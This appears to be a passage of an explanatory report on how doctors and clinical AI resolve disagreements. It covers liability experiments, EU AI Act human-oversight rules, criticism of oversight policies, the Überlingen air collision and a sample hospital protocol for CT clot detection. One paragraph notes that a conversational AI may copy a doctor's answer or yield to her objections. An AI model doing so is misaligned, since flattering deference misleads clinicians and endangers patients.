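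### Blame for choosing the wrong treatment

In the radiology cases, the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. Disputes over treatment are less clear-cut, because a patient can be harmed whether the doctor follows the AI or overrules it. Legal scholars have worried that negligence law would discourage doctors from following an AI that recommends unusual treatment, since courts tend to favour standard care.

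In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

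| AI's advice and doctor's response | US public (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German physicians (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

In all three groups, the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose, going against both the AI and normal practice, got the lowest rating. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, doctors got similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected its advice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law need not stop doctors from using AI, and that it strongly encourages them to follow an AI that recommends standard care.

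The conclusion about nonstandard advice is less secure for the German physicians. Their ratings are compatible with a preference of up to about 0.7 points for accepting it, which would be as large as the penalty for rejecting standard advice. This group matters most for German law because courts there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All the averages were above the middle of the scale, so people generally considered even the least popular decision fairly reasonable.

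Suppose a court regarded the full dose of blood thinners as standard care for Dr Parker's patient. If she followed PE-TER and the patient bled, her case would match the first row. If she chose monitoring and the patient died of a clot, it would match the second. Even if her medical reasons for preferring monitoring were excellent, she would still have a legal reason to prescribe the drugs.

But a doctor's risk of a lawsuit also depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient. The experiment could not measure this because the patient, Ella, was always harmed. A doctor who overrides an AI in the right cases will have fewer injured patients who could sue.

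### Why doctors may defer or order more tests

The mock verdicts suggest that a doctor takes a greater legal risk by dismissing an AI's warning than by acting on it. She can act on it by adopting the AI's answer or ordering a test to avoid choosing. Ordering tests or treatments mainly to avoid being sued is called *defensive medicine*. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about more follow-up scans and exams, which cost money and make patients anxious.

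In the German third-reader study, the review meetings recalled 838 women for more tests and rejected 712 flags that came only from the AI. If fear of lawsuits had led radiologists to recall those women too, the number of recalls would have risen by 85%. Some of the extra tests might have found cancers that the meetings missed, but radiologists who recalled everyone the AI flagged would no longer be screening out its false alarms.

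In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that physicians who treat severe injuries worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI, especially if the health record preserved its advice. Some hospitals already store AI findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. A hospital needs these records to learn whose overrides are right, but a patient's lawyer can also use them.

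No one knows how often this pressure changes decisions. The experiments measured jurors' opinions rather than doctors' behavior. The jurors answered a questionnaire individually, without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with one another, and a real jury might reach a different verdict after doing both.

Real verdicts are scarce, and experts told Bettelheim that there are few established precedents for how AI changes liability in a field like radiology. Such precedents may take some years to appear. Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois, found that the first lawsuits over new types of scan came more than ten years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

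### Is it negligent to override a better AI?

Some lawyers have asked whether a doctor should be liable simply for overriding an AI that is more accurate than most doctors. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that, in English law, she should not. A wrong choice is negligent only if it is unreasonable. Under the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

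The argument has two main parts. First, an AI's average says little about a particular case. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat *this* doctor with *this* patient, and a patient who sues would have to show that its superiority was decisive in their own case. Second, a doctor can act reasonably only on advice that she has some means of assessing. The article therefore proposes that a duty to follow an AI should arise only under certain conditions:

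- Regulators have approved the system, and it suits the patient.
- A recognised body, such as the one that issues England's clinical guidelines, has endorsed it.
- The doctor can understand in medical terms why it made the recommendation.

Even then, a doctor could depart from the advice if she explained why. Following an approved system would usually be a good defence if its advice turned out to be wrong, but not if the doctor had ignored the system's known limits or clear evidence against the advice. The article also says that a court may draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose relevant records. A doctor who leaves a disagreement out of the notes to protect herself could therefore make her position worse.

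The first part of the argument becomes weaker as AI improves, because fewer doctors will be better than the AI. The demand for reasons is also debatable. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without fully understanding how. If a good trial showed that patients did better when doctors followed a certain AI, it would be odd to excuse a doctor for ignoring it just because its advice could not be explained. The strongest point is that someone other than the individual doctor should decide when an AI is good enough to create a duty, since a doctor on a ward cannot validate software.

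This proposal concerns how courts should reason, and American jurors may not reason that way. As far as the published descriptions show, the jurors in the brain-bleed study did not learn whether anyone had endorsed the AI or whether its reasons made sense. Most still sided against the radiologist who contradicted it.

### Who else could pay

Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators. The researchers thought people put too much responsibility on doctors because they assume doctors control how the technology is used. In a European survey reported in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

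In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a seller's legal costs. In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

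The AMA represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in moving the cost elsewhere. Still, there is a good case for making a developer pay when its product gives bad advice that a doctor could not reasonably have recognised as bad. But this shield would mainly protect doctors who follow an AI. It might not cover a doctor who wrongly overrides good advice, because the harm comes from her decision. Unless lawmakers also protected reasonable overrides, doctors could face less legal risk for following an AI but the same risk as before for overriding it.

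Disclosure might help a doctor more when the doctor disagrees with the AI, because it could give jurors the error rates that made mock jurors more lenient in Bernstein's experiment.

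## Oversight rules and how to design them

Oversight rules apply before anyone is harmed, whereas courts judge a disagreement afterward. Most of these rules give a person the power to reject an AI's advice. Europe's main oversight rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including most medical AI and many systems for police, border guards and courts.

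### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. How much oversight it needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
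- remain aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The list mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. This is a serious omission, because in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the conflicts where it was right. A hospital could follow this part of the article by teaching its doctors to distrust AI, which could make their decisions worse.

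Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using software to match a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can drop it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty.

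If two checkers each wrongly confirmed 10% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 1%. Real checkers would probably do worse, because the software proposes people who look alike, and the same resemblance can fool both. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according to Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The check applies only to matches, so nobody has to review cases where the software fails to recognise someone.

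### When the rules apply

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment shortly before then postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for law enforcement and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including medical devices. Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, a date the original Act set for systems already on the market.

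Article 14 may never apply directly to medical AI. Device makers wanted the July amendment to exempt them, but Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that lawmakers refused. The European Commission has proposed a separate reform of the EU's medical-device laws that would have much the same effect. The law firm Osborne Clarke writes that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices under the proposal.

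Germany's association of testing companies warned against this change in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Its members would have an interest in keeping rules that require testing. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

### A power without instructions

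Professional guidance also gives doctors the final decision. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization says that people should stay in control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override an AI. It suggests ways to do this, such as deciding whether to use AI for a given decision, or having the AI rank several options instead of recommending one. It also says patients and the public should help decide where human supervision is needed.

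The American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for specified points at which a person intervenes, and say the physician should apply her own judgment earlier when a decision could do more harm. Specified points are more practical than a general right to override the AI, because a hospital can write them into its procedures. But neither organisation explains how a doctor should recognise that the AI is wrong.

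Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't explain when a person should override an AI system's decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the duty as overriding decisions "when necessary". IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says oversight relies on "the wisdom to know when an algorithmic decision needs questioning".

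A Nevada case reported by Scientific American shows what can happen without such instructions. A hospital's AI flagged possible sepsis in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and hospital protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Her nurse, Adam Hart, noticed a dialysis catheter, which meant the fluids could flood her lungs. The charge nurse told him to follow the alert, but he refused, and a physician gave the patient a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital later stressed that its AI tools only support clinicians' judgment.

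The AI may have been right about the sepsis, but the protocol was dangerous because it required treatment after an alert without a check for whether the patient was on dialysis. Hart also had to defy a colleague to raise the problem. A better protocol would have listed dialysis as a reason to stop and call a physician.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks many oversight policies do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. A policy that relies on them to do so gives false reassurance, which allows an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and leave its front-line workers to take the blame.

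Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before adopting one, and to show evidence that its staff can do the oversight it plans. The public would then review the agency's case.

Others have similar doubts about doctors. The US health research agency AHRQ warns that people are not always effective reviewers of AI output. An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which Medical Economics reported in August 2026, argued that where AI is consistently better than people, having people correct it is likely to make the results worse. Both Green's argument and the essay's reflect doubt that people know when to intervene, though Green's concern is that they will fail to stop bad algorithms and the essay's is that they will make good ones less accurate.

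The best reply is that how well people oversee AI depends on the arrangement. Most of the discouraging results come from experiments in which one person saw the advice and had to resolve any disagreement with it alone. Allegheny County's screeners did better, often making the right decision when a fault had lowered a family's score, because they had heard the call and could look up the records. An overseer can also be valuable in a rare breakdown without improving the average decision.

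This reply supports Green's demand for evidence, provided that agencies apply the same standard to decisions made without an algorithm. If unaided officials make more mistakes, delaying a better system also harms people. The reply doesn't justify a policy that only grants a power to override.

### The Überlingen collision

Aviation has a rule that specifies who should prevail. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems aboard the two aircraft, which coordinate their advice by radio, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

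The Boeing's crew followed the system, while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what the systems had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided less than 40 seconds after the systems' first instructions, killing all 71 people aboard.

German investigators reported in 2004 that the rules on airborne collision avoidance systems had been incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow the system's instruction immediately, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the danger has passed.

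The rule suits this situation because the crew has only seconds to act and can't investigate. Engineers have tested the system extensively on one narrow task, and everyone involved wants the same outcome. Most importantly, the two aircraft have to maneuver differently. Two crews with good judgment can still collide if one follows the controller and the other follows the machine, so a fixed priority is useful even apart from which adviser is more accurate.

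The collision-avoidance system is conventional software, but the reasons for the rule would apply equally to an AI. In a hospital, the closest equivalent may be an automated defibrillator, which analyses a heart rhythm and tells a rescuer whether to give a shock. Dr Parker's decision about blood thinners is very different because she can order a test or call a colleague, the dispute is partly about what her patient wants, and PE-TER's treatment advice has no comparable record of testing.

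### Choosing who takes part

Before a hospital writes rules for disagreements between doctors and AI, it should ask whether both need to be involved. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes that a doctor using AI should have to perform better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone. It re-analysed 8,723 readings in six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than those without it but worse than the AI alone.

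Two of the six settings involved melanoma and seem to use the same decisions as Wies and colleagues, so they aren't new evidence. In one of the two, the shortfall against the AI was just under two standard errors and could be due to chance. The ranking can also be very different in other settings. On a coding benchmark, the AI alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and people with AI passed 31.11%.

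Amin and colleagues' 2026 framework helps predict which result a hospital will get, based on how accurate the AI is relative to the person and how much their evidence overlaps. The table applies their formula with the same settings as before. Each cell gives the best arrangement, its expected squared error, and the error of the next best arrangement.

| AI's precision | 20% of the AI's clues are shared | 70% are shared |
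|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (weaker than the person) | Person with AI (0.444; 0.500) | Person alone (0.500; 0.514) |
| 1.0 (equal) | Person with AI (0.378; 0.500) | Person with AI (0.489; 0.500) |
| 1.4 (stronger) | Person with AI (0.343; 0.417) | AI alone (0.417; 0.464) |

When the overlap between the doctor's clues and the AI's is small, working together is best in all three rows. When it is large, they should work together only if they are about equally good, and even then the gain is tiny. A hospital can't observe the overlap, but it can estimate it by having both judge the same few hundred past cases and counting how often they make the same mistake.

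Article 14 wouldn't by itself rule out the bottom-right cell, though other laws might. The article requires that people be able to oversee and stop a system, not that they make every decision. The formula measures only average error, so it leaves out accountability and the chance that the AI will fail in a new way.

The best arrangement may differ from case to case within one hospital. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* proposes sorting scans into zones where the AI is reliably right and a grey zone where it isn't. In that study, radiologists were least accurate on the scans that the AI was surest were low-risk, because they raised many false alarms. This is partly because the strictest low-risk zone contains no cancers, so a false alarm is the only mistake a radiologist can make there. Still, the result suggests that a second reading of those scans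 would add little except unnecessary recalls.

### Recording an answer before the advice

If the doctor and the AI both take part, the hospital can ask the doctor to record her own answer before she sees the AI's. The hospital can then tell whether she agreed with the AI or deferred to it. Recording an answer takes only a few seconds for a yes-or-no question but much longer for a treatment plan, and she may then anchor on her answer.

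There is strong evidence that this step helps measure disagreement, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians worked with an AI in sequence and others used it alongside their own reasoning. The second group agreed with the AI less, but accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. The study had only 11 physicians, and all three trainees were in the second group, so the order of work may not explain the difference in agreement.

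A conversational AI should also commit to an answer before it receives the doctor's, because it may otherwise copy her or yield to her objections. Lopez and colleagues also instructed their models to analyse the case and then label each suggestion in the combined list as the AI's, the clinician's or both. A doctor reading the list can then see which ideas were originally her own.

### Deciding which conflicts to escalate

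Second opinions take up senior doctors' time, so a hospital should save them for disagreements where a mistake would be serious and there is time to prevent it.

| | There is time to ask | There is no time |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake would be hard to undo | Another test or an independent second reader | A default set in advance |
| A mistake would be easy to undo | The doctor decides and checks again later | The doctor decides at once |

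The re-analysis of tie-breakers supports using a second reader, although no hospital tested this live. Further testing is simpler to justify because it adds evidence instead of another opinion. *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* suggests further review or an MRI scan when a radiologist and an AI disagree. In the paper, the two agreed about 35 of 46 patients' cancers and were right about 33 of those. Two errors in 35 agreements are consistent with a true error rate of about 1% to 19%, so a hospital would need to check some agreements too.

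### Asking for reasons

A hospital may require clinicians to give reasons when they override an AI, both to discourage careless overrides and to learn what the AI is missing. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* recommends a standard way to document cases in which a clinician departs from an AI's advice. It also suggests questions for supervisors to ask trainees, such as what would change their minds and what follow-up the uncertainty calls for. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach improves decisions.

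Asking for reasons only when someone overrides the AI makes deference easier. If a tired doctor has to write a paragraph to disagree but only click once to agree, she may agree just to avoid the writing. Allegheny County created a similar imbalance by requiring a supervisor's approval for only some overrides.

Under a fairer rule, doctors would answer the same short question after every conflict, whichever side they end up on. Jongsma and Sand object that agreement also needs justification, which suggests asking in every case. That would take a lot of time, and doctors would soon start pasting in the same sentence. Asking about a random sample of agreements would take less time. These proposals rest mostly on an argument about incentives, so a hospital should try them on a small scale first.

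### Showing the right error rate

Displaying an AI's accuracy costs almost nothing, but the experiments gave mixed results on whether it changes how people use the advice.

Overall accuracy is the wrong figure for a doctor to use when deciding how to resolve a disagreement with an AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot in the lung. A radiologist and an AI each detect 90% of the clots and wrongly flag 5% of the other patients, and their errors are independent.

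| | Clot | No clot |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a clot | 81 | 2 |
| Only the AI reports one | 9 | 43 |
| Only the radiologist reports one | 9 | 43 |
| Neither reports one | 1 | 812 |

The AI is right about 94.5% of all patients. But when it alone reports a clot, it is right in only 9 of 52 cases, or 17%. When the radiologist alone reports one, the AI is right in 43 of 52, or 83%. A radiologist who saw "94.5% accurate" next to an unexpected flag would trust the flag far too much. She would learn more from a message such as "When you saw no clot and the AI did, there was a clot in about one case in six."

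A hospital can calculate this figure only if it records first answers and later finds out which were right. The figure would also need regular updates, since it changes with the patients, the software and the radiologists.

### Checking the log against outcomes

The most useful record of a disagreement includes the clinician's and the AI's first answers, the final decision and what happened to the patient. Collecting outcomes takes staff time, and the record could become evidence in a lawsuit.

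*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied five years of the use of AI to detect lung clots. When radiologists had rejected the AI's flag, none of the follow-up scans showed the same disagreement. This could mean that the flags were false alarms, that the clots had dissolved, or that the radiologist later saw the clot that the AI had flagged. Doctors don't order follow-up scans at random, so the patients who had them may differ from the rest.

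A hospital can reduce these problems by deciding in advance which cases to check, including a random sample of agreements. If it checks *n* agreements and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate among agreements is below 3/*n*, so it would need about 300 error-free cases to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Testing people with good and bad advice

A hospital can test how its staff respond to bad AI advice before real patients are involved. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform when an AI is doing well, moderately and badly. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes their largest study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated how concerned they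 were about each patient with no AI help, with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages measure the change in participants' concern relative to how well they distinguished emergencies from other patients without AI. For example, if they had rated emergencies three points higher than other patients on average without AI, a 100% decline would eliminate that three-point difference.

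Participants had handled some of these cases easily without AI, so the bad predictions made them worse at something they could already do. Adding notes that didn't support the prediction hardly helped. Most participants were students, and experienced nurses might be better at resisting bad predictions. However, the researchers report that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who recovers from its mistakes.

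An average would hide this danger. Suppose an AI improves performance by 60% on 95 cases and worsens it by 110% on five. The average gain is still more than 50%, even if the patients in those five cases die. Morey and colleagues therefore want organisations to report good, mediocre and bad AI performance separately. They also warn against patching each failure and assuming the system is then safe, because no test can cover every situation.

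The method is slow and expensive compared with testing the AI alone, and its inventors have an interest in promoting it. It also finds weaknesses without showing how often they will matter, since the testers choose the bad advice. But it addresses Green's criticism by producing evidence about whether staff can do what the policy expects of them. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic version in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, putting physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, an AI adviser and a nurse played by an experimenter.

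### A worked protocol for one hospital

The following protocol is an illustration for a hospital that uses an AI to look for lung clots on CT scans, with the same error rates as in the table of 1,000 patients. The hospital has already tested its radiologists with deliberately wrong advice. Its own specialists would have to set the medical details.

**1. First reading.** The radiologist records "clot", "no clot" or "uncertain" before the AI's answer appears. The AI doesn't receive her answer either. If they agree, the scan goes straight to the treating doctor.

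**2. Second look.** The radiologist and the AI disagree about 104 of the 1,000 scans. For each one, the radiologist checks for obvious errors, such as a blurred image or the wrong patient's scan, and looks at the region the AI has marked. The screen shows how often the AI has been right in this type of disagreement. She keeps or changes her answer and picks a reason from a short list, with space to add her own.

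**3. Second reader.** Suppose half of the conflicts persist, leaving 52. A second radiologist reads those scans without seeing either answer. The hospital also puts a random 5% of the agreed scans, about 45, into the same queue so she can't assume every scan is disputed. For disputed scans, the hospital reports her answer. If she contradicts an agreed answer, the two radiologists discuss the scan, and they call the treating doctor if the report changes. At five minutes a scan, the 97 readings take about eight hours.

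**4. Treatment.** The treating doctor decides what to do about the result. If she and a system like PE-TER disagree about blood thinners, she checks whether the system has all the facts and asks the patient how they feel about the risks of a clot and of a bleed. Another reading of the scan won't help. She records both recommendations in the patient's notes, along with the reason for her decision and what would make her change it.

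A hospital can decide in advance what to do when nobody can settle a disagreement in time. Suppose that at three in the morning the AI reports a clot, the radiologist still sees none, and the second reader can't answer for an hour, while the patient is getting more breathless. Under the hospital's rule, if either the AI or the radiologist reports a clot and the patient has no unusual risk of bleeding, the doctor gives a short-acting blood thinner. The AI will be wrong in most of these conflicts, but an untreated clot can kill, and the drug is easy to stop and wears off within hours.

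The default doesn't allow the doctor to give a clot-dissolving drug on the AI's advice alone, because that drug's bleeding risk is greater. It also doesn't apply to patients who have bled before, such as Dr Parker's. For them, the bedside doctor decides, perhaps with the help of a heart ultrasound. The default expires when the second reader answers, and the doctor who takes over in the morning has to confirm or change the treatment.

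**6. Later audit.** Three months later, reviewers follow up on all 104 conflicts and the sampled agreements. They check later scans, deaths and new clot diagnoses, and reread the images without knowing who gave which answer. They count the results separately for each type of conflict. Because they sample only about 45 agreements per 1,000 scans, they would need about 6,700 scans to collect 300 agreements.

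The hospital decides before the audit which results would make it act. It expects about nine real clots among the 52 flags that come only from the AI. If the reviewers found none, the hospital would raise the AI's threshold or suspend its flags while the developer investigated. If they found 25, radiologists would be missing far more than expected, and the hospital would look for what those scans had in common. It would also act if several radiologists kept rejecting the same kind of flag and turned out to be right, but it wouldn't judge any one radiologist on a handful of overrides.
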